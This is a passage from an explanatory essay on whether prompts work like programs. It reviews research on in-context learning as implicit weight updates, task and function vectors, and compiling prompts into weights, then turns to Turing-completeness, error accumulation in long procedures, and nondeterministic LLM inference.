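In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward layer and goes straight into the block's final sum. Changing W does not account for this second route, so Dherin and colleagues add δA to the bias, a fixed vector that the original transformer design adds at the end of the feed-forward layer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the derivation to every position in the text and to blocks that rescale their vectors before each layer, as most LLMs do. Innocenti and Achour, who wrote it, tested the extension only on linear regression, with a five-layer network.

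Many recent models have no bias that could make up the difference, but *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) identifies other parameters that can. In Google's Gemma, these are the trained scaling factors that multiply each entry of the feed-forward layer's output. In Llama and Falcon, a second rank-1 change, to the last matrix of the feed-forward layer, does the same. The paper's general theorem requires that, for any change in the feed-forward layer's input, some parameter change can compensate, and that another can add any desired vector to the layer's output. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, also meet these conditions.

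The proof for a whole network goes block by block. A suitable change makes the first block's output the same without the prompt as with it. The second block then receives the same input in both cases, so a suitable change can match its output too, and so on to the last block.

To test this, Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an irritated robot. They then removed the prompt and had the model write the forecast with altered weights, which they recalculated for every new token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original. With the less precise 16-bit arithmetic common in practice, only 87.5% of the tokens matched, because the method divides by very small numbers. A more stable calculation raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon and when the prompt included an image.

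These tests confirm that the algebra applies to models people use. They don't show how such a model infers from three labelled reviews that the task is to label reviews, and Goldwaser and colleagues say that the equivalence does not show that a transformer carries out this learning procedure. Finding out requires experiments on the vectors inside trained models.

### Vectors that represent tasks

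In 2023, two groups found that a single vector could carry much of the information in a few-shot prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct continuation is "Yellow". They suspected that the model's early blocks turn the examples into a description of the task, stored at the final arrow, and that the later blocks apply it to the word before that arrow.

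To separate the two steps, they ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and copied the vector at the final arrow from a block partway through the network. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the vector at the arrow in the same block with the copy. The model now had access to the examples only through this vector, which it had computed without "Corn" in the prompt.

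Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without the vector or the examples, the models reached only 10–20%. The researchers also gave a model examples of one task and the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt that turned them into "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

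Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such information to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the end of prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head was evidently carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest effects. These heads mostly attended to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

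The researchers added this vector about a third of the way through the network while the model processed a word with no examples or instructions. On six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and French translation, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector could recover. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text such as "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave an antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

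Adding the vector in late blocks had much less effect, which suggests that the blocks in between perform most of the computation for the task. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references in programming, which let one piece of code call another without containing it. On this view, the examples in a simple prompt produce something like the name of a procedure, and the procedure is in the weights. This supports Reynolds and McDonell's account, at least for tasks like finding antonyms.

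### Corrections to the single-vector account

Induction heads turned out to matter less for these tasks than Olsson and colleagues had suggested. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models with up to seven billion weights by replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks. Disabling the heads that form function vectors greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with over a billion weights, disabling only the induction heads that don't also help form function vectors reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads.

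Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement mainly to different measurements. The earlier study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which differs from accuracy on a task with examples. The two mechanisms are still related. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, while none changed in the opposite direction. Copying may therefore be a step towards more abstract uses of the prompt.

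A single vector also cannot represent every task that examples can. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, asked Llama-7B to swap the case of letters, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". With ten examples in the prompt, the model was always right, but with only a task vector it was right 55% of the time. It usually produced the correct letter, but often in the wrong case. Vectors for changing case in just one direction had accuracies of 91% and 99%.

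Dong and colleagues had predicted this failure from a theory of simplified transformers, in which a task vector acts like one blended example and can only produce a rank-1 mapping. Every output of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same vector. If the matrix turns x into y and y into x, then both must be multiples of that vector, and the swap works only if y = x or y = −x. Consistent with this, task vectors still did fairly well at copying letters and finding antonyms, which the researchers treat as the cases y = x and y = −x.

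Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how the blend forms, mainly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They blocked attention so that the final position could use only one example at a time, and extracted a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction).

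Some examples get more weight in this sum than others. If the task is to capitalise letters, an example that turns "B" into "B" is ambiguous, because it also fits the task of copying letters. The function-vector heads attended more to unambiguous examples, and this difference grew when the examples could exchange information through attention in earlier blocks. Prompt writers often choose examples that rule out a wrong interpretation, and this experiment shows one way such examples can have disproportionate influence.

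*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports experiments on four models in which replacing the vector at one position never transferred a task, even though the task could be identified from the vectors with 100% accuracy. Replacing the vectors at several positions, about 30% of the way through the network, transferred it 96% of the time. The paper suggests that earlier methods succeeded because averaging over many prompts captured information that is spread across positions. This may explain Todd and colleagues' results, but Hendel and colleagues took each vector from a single prompt and still recovered most of the accuracy. The format of the answers may partly explain this unresolved conflict, since transfer in the newer experiments depended on whether the answers had compatible numbers of tokens.

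Accuracy may also be too lenient a test. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers had judged task vectors only by whether the model gave the right answer. A vector that fully replaced the examples would also reproduce the probabilities the model gives all the other answers when it sees the examples, and the paper proposes measuring how closely it does so.

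Most of this work uses examples, but most prompts now consist largely of instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Without any prompt, adding these vectors raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50%. But instructions and examples worked largely through different attention heads. The 20 most important heads for each had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, though for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much.

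In the same study, vectors from instructions were much more effective in instruction-tuned models. When the researchers added such a vector from an instruction-tuned model to the base model, the base model also performed the task better. Presumably the base model could already do these tasks, and instruction tuning mainly improved its ability to identify a task from a description.

### From prompts to lasting weights

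A prompt normally stops affecting the model when it leaves the context window. Several methods make the effect last or replace the prompt's words with something learned through training. In prompt tuning, introduced in 2021, developers leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small number of extra vectors, which they place before the vectors for the user's text. Unlike software that rewrites prompts to find better wording, prompt tuning adjusts numbers directly, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to any words.

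Context distillation changes the weights. Developers run a model with a prompt on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a copy to produce the same outputs without the prompt. Each prompt needs its own training run. To avoid that, researchers have trained a second network that takes a description of a task and generates an adapter, a small set of low-rank changes to add to the LLM's weights. Training this second network takes a lot of compute, but once trained, the network can produce an adapter for a new description in one pass.

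Dherin and colleagues' formula suggests a way to convert a prompt into a weight change without ordinary training. The conversion will usually be approximate because one fixed change has to suit many tokens, as the two-dimensional example shows. The change [[0, 0], [1, 1]] gives the right result for both tokens in that example. But for a third token, with attention outputs of (1, 1) without the prompt and (1, 2) with it, the altered weights give (2, 3) instead of the correct (2, 2). Changing the bias b by (0, 1) would work for all three tokens, because the prompt adds the same vector to each one's attention output. In a real model, the prompt affects different tokens differently, so neither a fixed matrix nor a fixed vector is exact.

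Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore compute the best compromise. They run the model on a set of sample texts with and without an instruction, and record the difference in attention output at every token. The average difference becomes a fixed vector, and the method of least squares finds the matrix with the smallest total error. They repeat this for each layer and add the results to the weights. With Gemma 3 1B, they obtained these accuracies:

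| Task | With the prompt, original weights | Without the prompt, altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming the capital of a country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a made-up dictionary of 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Looking up a made-up dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

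The arithmetic tasks needed only ten sample texts. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results for translation and capitals as highly comparable to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals. The failure on capitals is odd, because the model must already have stored most of them, and the new weights only had to specify which fact to return. In another test, the altered model rewrote toxic comments and left 6.2% of them toxic, about the same as the prompted model's 6.7%. But its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference rewrites, scoring 62 compared with 68.

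Karpathy distinguishes Software 2.0 from Software 3.0 by whether developers change the weights or the text. These methods show that he combined two distinctions, how developers produce a program and where it is stored. The vectors from prompt tuning occupy the same place as a prompt, but they come from training on examples, and nobody can read them. A converted instruction is stored in the weights, but a person wrote it and can revise it in English. A company might write and test a prompt as text, then convert it into altered weights, much as a programmer compiles source code, so that the model no longer has to process the same instructions with every request.

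So far, though, the conversion is much less faithful than a compiler. A developer whose prompt passed its tests would have to test the altered weights again, because accuracy can fall as far as it did for capitals. With the made-up dictionaries, accuracy also dropped sharply when the questions were worded differently from the sample texts, which suggests that the new weights had partly captured the form of the questions rather than the contents of the dictionary.

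## Is a prompted model a general-purpose computer?

A pocket calculator and a laptop both compute, but only the laptop can run programs that its makers never thought of. Computer scientists define this ability using the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out its value for every input, and a system is Turing-complete if it can compute every computable function. Python is Turing-complete, given unlimited memory. A prompted LLM would be Turing-complete if, for every computable function, some prompt made the model compute it without any change to its weights.

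### A transformer that can run any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a model with this property can exist. Their theorem concerns a single transformer Γ of fixed size. For every computable function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

Here tokenize turns the input into tokens, the dot joins them to the prompt, generate runs Γ until it stops, and readout extracts the answer from Γ's output.

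The theorem is not trivial, because no component of this arrangement could supply the answers on its own. The same Γ is used for infinitely many functions, so its weights cannot hold a separate solution for each. Each function has one prompt for all inputs, so the prompt cannot list the answers. Tokenize and readout cannot compute the answers in general, because they take time proportional to the length of the text they handle, and many computable functions need far more.

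Qiu and colleagues designed Γ's layers by hand, without training, to carry out the instructions of a simple machine with two tapes, A and B. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and blank cells hold 0. A program is a list of instructions numbered from 0. The instructions for tape A are listed below, and tape B has its own versions of all but the last.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| AL, AR | Move the head on tape A one cell left or right |
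| A0, A1 | Write 0 or 1 in the current cell |
| A?k | If the current cell holds 1, go to instruction k; otherwise continue |
| A!k | If the current cell holds 0, go to instruction k; otherwise continue |
| # | Halt |

This program flips the current cell of tape A:

```
0   A?3
1   A1
2   #
3   A0
4   #
```

If the cell holds 0, the machine writes 1 and halts at instruction 2. If the cell holds 1, the machine jumps to instruction 3, writes 0 and halts at instruction 4.

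In the prompt, most instructions become a single token. Jumps need more, because a program can be any length and Γ has a vocabulary of only 23 tokens. The prompt therefore gives the distance of a jump as a row of plus signs (forwards) or minus signs (backwards). Apart from a mark at each end, the whole prompt is

```
A? + + + @ A1 # A0 #
```

Γ runs the program by writing down every step in its chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can use as working memory. It copies most instructions unchanged. For a jump instruction, it writes "=" and the distance if the condition holds, and "/" if it doesn't. For the flipping program, Γ therefore writes `/ A1 #` if the cell holds 0 and `= + + + @ A0 #` if it holds 1. Γ then writes out the result.

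The input is encoded in the same form, as if earlier steps had written it on tape A and then jumped back to instruction 0. Each input bit occupies two cells, a 1 followed by the bit itself, so that Γ can distinguish a 0 in the input from a blank cell. The flipping program would need an extra AR at the beginning to negate a one-bit input.

Qiu and colleagues show how to rewrite any two-tape Turing machine as a program of this kind, with 27 instructions for each non-halting state. If the machine takes t steps, Γ generates a number of tokens proportional to t. For Turing machines with more tapes, the number of tokens grows at most in proportion to t log t. Γ is therefore reasonably efficient by theoretical standards.

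### From the theorem to trained models

Γ depends on exact arithmetic because of how it finds the contents of a cell. The position of a tape head is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. Γ has to find earlier points in the record where this total, s, had the same value as now. Attention computes averages, so after n tokens it can supply s/n and 1/n but not s. Scaling this pair to length one gives (s, 1)/√(s² + 1), which does not depend on n. If two such vectors serve as a query and a key, their score is exactly 1 when the totals match and less than 1 when they differ.

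The difference can be very small. For totals of 10,000 and 10,001, the score is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which 64-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so Γ could select a neighbouring cell instead of the right one. Γ also needs hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score or splits it equally between ties. A real transformer spreads some weight over every position, so it would blend the right cell with the wrong ones.

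The need for ever greater precision comes from this particular construction. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reports that Li and Wang later proved that transformers of fixed size and precision can also be Turing-complete. Their construction is slow because the number of tokens needed to simulate one step grows at least in proportion to the memory the computation uses.

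Both results require an unlimited context window. Γ never erases anything, so the size of its window limits how long it can run as well as how much it can store. With a million-token window, it has to finish within a million tokens. A laptop's memory is also finite, but it can be overwritten, so the laptop can run for years.

The theorem shows that a fixed network can, in principle, run arbitrary new programs supplied as text. It doesn't establish anything about the models people use, because it would still be true if no trained network behaved like Γ. It also doesn't cover English prompts, since its prompts are machine code that Γ executes without understanding any human language.

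A more direct approach for a particular trained model is to put the instruction table above in its context window. The table takes only a few lines, and a current LLM can almost certainly use it to run the flipping program. An LLM that could do the same for every program in this notation, for any number of steps and with software to extend its memory, would also be Turing-complete. Whether a trained model is Turing-complete therefore depends mostly on how long it can keep running a program without a mistake.

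Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, showed that training can produce a network that keeps computing for a long time. Their transformer has 59.5 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It runs programs in MicroPy, a simplified but Turing-complete language with procedures, conditions and recursion. At each step, the network either looks something up in its context or replaces an expression with a simpler one, and there are only a few kinds of each. It learned these steps from random, meaningless programs whose traces (records of execution) had at most 128 lines. It then ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication, and got every token right on traces of up to 7,552 lines.

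Software called PENCIL made such long runs possible. When the network finishes part of a computation, PENCIL deletes the intermediate steps and keeps the result, much as a conventional computer frees a function's working memory when the function returns. The window then only has to hold what the program needs to remember at one time. The results apply to programs that fit in a window of 4,096 tokens, and the network can only run MicroPy. An LLM, by contrast, has to follow instructions in English, which has no short list of step types to learn.

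### How small errors limit long runs

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of n correct steps in a row is then pⁿ. Setting this to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which half of all runs succeed:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a run has an even chance of an error within 69 steps. That number rises to 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%, so reducing the error rate to a tenth allows runs about ten times as long. Conventional hardware needs much higher accuracy because it executes so many steps. A processor that executed three billion instructions a second and got one in a billion wrong would have an even chance of an error within a quarter of a second.

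*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and concludes that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks negligible on a test of single steps, allows a model to complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of failure, whatever has happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. It underestimates how far a model can go if the model checks its work, or if some inputs are much harder than others. Suppose a model is always right on half its inputs and has 98% accuracy per step on the rest. Its average accuracy on the first step is 99%, so by the formula about one run in a thousand will get through 693 steps, but half of them will. If accuracy falls as the text gets longer, the formula overestimates how far a model can go.

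### Adding up numbers for a long time

Sinha and colleagues measured execution separately from planning by giving models everything the task required. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers told the models to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

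Nearly all the models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, a model with a constant accuracy of about 95% per step would fail this often, so accuracy on the first step was a poor guide to accuracy on later ones.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models did better with long error-free histories, but self-conditioning affected even models with more than 200 billion weights.

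Self-conditioning makes a run worse after a mistake, so it cannot explain the first mistake. This matters a great deal for an agent that has made one recoverable mistake and has a hundred steps left, but it hardly matters for a sum, because the total is already wrong.

Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain this result.

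In another test, models received many words at once and had to return the sum. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could handle while still being right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one per 10,000 steps.

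That is impressive for a model that nobody designed to do sums, but addition is an easy test. As the researchers acknowledge, a model can add the numbers in any order, so it can split the list into groups and total each one separately. Most programs do not allow this, because each step needs the result of the one before.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A better-known experiment used puzzles in which the order does matter. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage. A larger disk may never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, asked reasoning models (LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought) to list every move. Each model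 made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked the moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight. On this puzzle and three others, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each had a size beyond which they almost never succeeded. Near that size, the models began to write less before answering, although they had plenty of tokens left.

In the experiment that matters most to the view of prompts as programs, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as they had without it, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle with jumping checkers.

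Lawsen (2025) replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiment had tested the wrong thing. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, a criticism that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also makes. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves could exceed the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped deliberately, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

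In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, and pointed out that models already failed on a solvable river crossing of 11 moves. The output limit of 64,000 tokens cannot explain the failures with eight disks, because the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of ten per move. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

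Asking a model for a program can show whether it understands the puzzle, but not whether it can execute a procedure, because a conventional computer runs the program. Lawsen's result and Apple's are compatible. Together they support Sinha and colleagues' view that these models had the right procedure but made mistakes carrying it out, which means they are better at writing programs than at executing them.

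The failures do not fit a constant error rate. If half of the eight-disk runs had failed by move 40, a constant rate would mean 58% success on the 31 moves for five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. The same model got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The chance of a mistake evidently depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves.

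These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed don't indicate what current models can do.

### Longer procedures in 2026

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that nobody can shorten or guess. MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit number by scrambling four 32-bit numbers through 64 rounds, and an error in any round almost always changes the result completely. In the main experiment, the model called exact software tools for each operation instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and it had to pass the right numbers from one call to the next, for 196 calls in all.

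Of the 34 runs that produced a result, 21 (62%) were correct. If errors were independent, that would mean about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 sessions never produced a result, and nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls. Pai and Xian exclude the 71 sessions from the success rate because they include abandoned development runs. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 20%.

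In seven long runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. Independent mistakes would not keep repeating that skip. When the serving software removed the model's earlier reasoning between calls, the success rate collapsed, although the weights and prompt stayed the same. Moving that reasoning into the model's visible messages did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. An LLM's reliability as a computer therefore depends partly on the conventional software around it.

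This experiment used only one medium-sized open model and one procedure, but the result is notable. The model, with about 5.5 billion weights in use at a time, sometimes carried four large numbers through 196 steps, while a year earlier models of its size could not keep a running total for 15 turns. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, which could write a chain of thought and had tools to do the sums.

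Researchers have also tested the best current models on long tasks, but without supplying the procedure. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks for agents into successive segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. They passed all six segments in 47% and 16% of runs, respectively. These figures illustrate how errors compound (0.88⁶ is 0.46 and 0.74⁶ is 0.16), but they do not show that errors are independent, because the averages are geometric means. The sixth power of such a mean gives the proportion of runs that pass all six segments, whether or not failures are connected. The agents also had to work out what to do, so their errors were not purely errors of execution.

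### When the procedure is more explicit

Programmers usually make a procedure more reliable by spelling it out. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) tested whether this works for prompts. FASTRIC is a method for writing a prompt as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. In the test, the model played a kindergarten mathematics tutor with three states: choosing a level, easy questions and hard questions. After each question, the pupil could say "more" to stay at the same level or "change" to switch levels.

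Jin wrote four versions of the prompt, from a loose description to numbered steps with explicit waits and a list of critical rules. Three models then ran the same scripted 21-turn lesson 20 times with each version. The score was the proportion of turns completed before the model first departed from the procedure.

| Model | Loosest prompt | Second | Third | Most explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
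| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored perfectly with the most explicit prompt, but ChatGPT-5 did worse with it than with any of the other three. Jin found that ChatGPT-5 had rejected the pupil's "more" early in the script because the prompt had "MORE" in capitals. A run that failed there would score 6/21, or 0.29. If 17 runs had failed there and the other three had been perfect, the average would be 0.39, with the same spread that Jin reports. The mismatch in capitalization may therefore account for nearly the whole drop in ChatGPT-5's score.

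ChatGPT-5 may have been right to reject "more". The most explicit prompt told the tutor to reject any command that was not "MORE" or "CHANGE", and a Python program that compared the pupil's word with "MORE" would also have rejected "more". Jin wanted the tutor to ignore capitals but had not written this in the prompt; DeepSeek-V3.2 did so anyway. The low score therefore reflects a mismatch between the prompt and Jin's intention more than a failure to execute the prompt. A programmer can look up whether a programming language distinguishes capital letters, but Jin had to find out separately for each model.

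The study covers one short lesson, three models and one script, and people scored the runs by hand. Its results are enough to refute the idea that a more explicit procedure is always safer, but not to establish which level of detail suits which model. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) also found failures in a more mechanical task, executing simple finite-state machines. Models became less accurate as the number of actions grew, and early mistakes led to later ones.

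### Supplied rules and old habits

An interpreter gives a symbol whatever meaning the language's rules assign to it. An LLM is trained on a vast amount of code in which "+" means addition, and may keep treating it as addition after a prompt redefines it. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small C-like language. The prompt contained the language's grammar, its formal rules and a program. The model had to decide whether the program would run without an error and, if not, which numbered rule covered the error.

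The researchers began with 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each, with errors such as division by zero. They also tried two changes to the language. The first swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "*" meant division. The second replaced the usual symbols with unfamiliar ones. Under the first change, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero, but a model that applies the usual meaning of `*` will treat it as a valid multiplication.

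The strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, achieved these accuracies with one of the two sets of formal rules that the researchers tried:

| Programs | Usual symbols | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people (median 19 lines) | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Generated at random (median 786 lines) | 89% | 58% | 68% |

On the short programs, the model applied the rules almost perfectly to symbols with no usual meaning in code, but much less well to familiar symbols whose meanings had been exchanged. This is good evidence that the usual meanings interfered. Most of the other models, however, did worse with the unfamiliar symbols than with the exchanged ones. On programs written by people, the median fall in accuracy was 32 percentage points for unfamiliar symbols and 19 for exchanged meanings. Unfamiliar symbols have no usual meaning to interfere, so these models seem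 to have relied on familiar notation to follow the rules.

A model got no credit if it identified the error but cited the wrong rule number. Such cases were only a minority of the three strongest models' mistakes on the short programs. More often, these models declared a faulty program valid. The tests included only open models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models. A related study with longer tasks, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), found that most models failed entirely when they had to keep track of a program's state and apply supplied rules over a long execution. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of its time, consistently handled altered rules, so the difficulty may shrink as models improve.

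## Does the same prompt give the same result?

The textbook classifier gives the Stallone review the same probability every time it runs. A prompted LLM's label for the review may change when a developer resends the same prompt, when the developer changes the prompt's wording or layout, or when the review changes in a detail unrelated to whether the critic liked the film. These variations have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

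### Sending the identical prompt again

At the end of each pass, the network produces a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, using a setting T called the temperature:

Pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The software then usually picks a token at random in these proportions, a step known as sampling. Suppose only "negative" and "positive" are plausible labels for the Stallone review, and "negative" scores 2 points higher. At T = 1, "negative" has a probability of 0.88, so about one run in eight returns the wrong label. Halving the temperature raises the probability to 0.98, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 0.73. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

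A run that uses sampling can in principle be repeated. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A developer who fixed the seed would therefore get the same text from an LLM every time if the scores were also the same, but in practice the scores often vary between runs.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

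Computers store most fractional numbers in a form called floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose digits, so the order can change the total. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added up the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

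Multiplying the same two matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time. LLMs run on GPUs, and a common explanation for why the same prompt can give different results was that a GPU divides a sum among many cores and combines their results in whatever order the cores finish. That would make the total vary from run to run, but Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that the routines LLMs use to produce text don't combine results in this way.

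The company traced the variation to batching. A busy server processes many users' requests together to make better use of the hardware. With a large batch, the server can compute each long sum on a single core. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the server may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the scores. The number of other people using the service is therefore an extra input to a user's program, and one the user can't control.

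A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. But if it reverses their order, all the later text can change, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times, at temperature 0, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

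To fix this, the company rewrote the routines that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, a standard routine might split 1,000 positions into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts the next. The new routine always uses parts of 256, which leaves a last part of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

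The fix makes the model slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the ordinary routines and 55 seconds with the new ones. A better attention routine reduced the 55 seconds to 42. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the research organisation LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for its own version, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different workloads. The LMSYS version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable at temperatures above 0.

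More than a year later, repeatable output is still an option that developers have to turn on. In vLLM, a popular program for running LLMs, the feature is in beta and may reduce speed, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that even with a consistent order within each batch, changing the number of GPUs a large model runs on can change its output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) store the weights in 16 bits but do all the arithmetic in 32, which makes the rounding errors much smaller instead of controlling the order of the arithmetic. People who rent a model can use these methods only if the provider does.

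A model can give the same output every time and still be wrong. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were right, since Queens is part of New York City, but a model that always named Boston would have been repeatable and wrong. Suppose that a prompt has a 90% chance of labelling any given review correctly. With a fixed seed and a fixed order of addition, each review will always get the same label, but about a tenth of the labels will still be wrong. Repeatability lets the developer debug, because a fault that appeared once will appear again, and if the output changes after an edit to the prompt, the edit must have caused it.

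### Changing the words or the layout

Even when a model gives repeatable answers, it does so only for the exact same sequence of tokens. If a developer adds a space or replaces a colon with a dash, the model receives a different input and may give a different answer.

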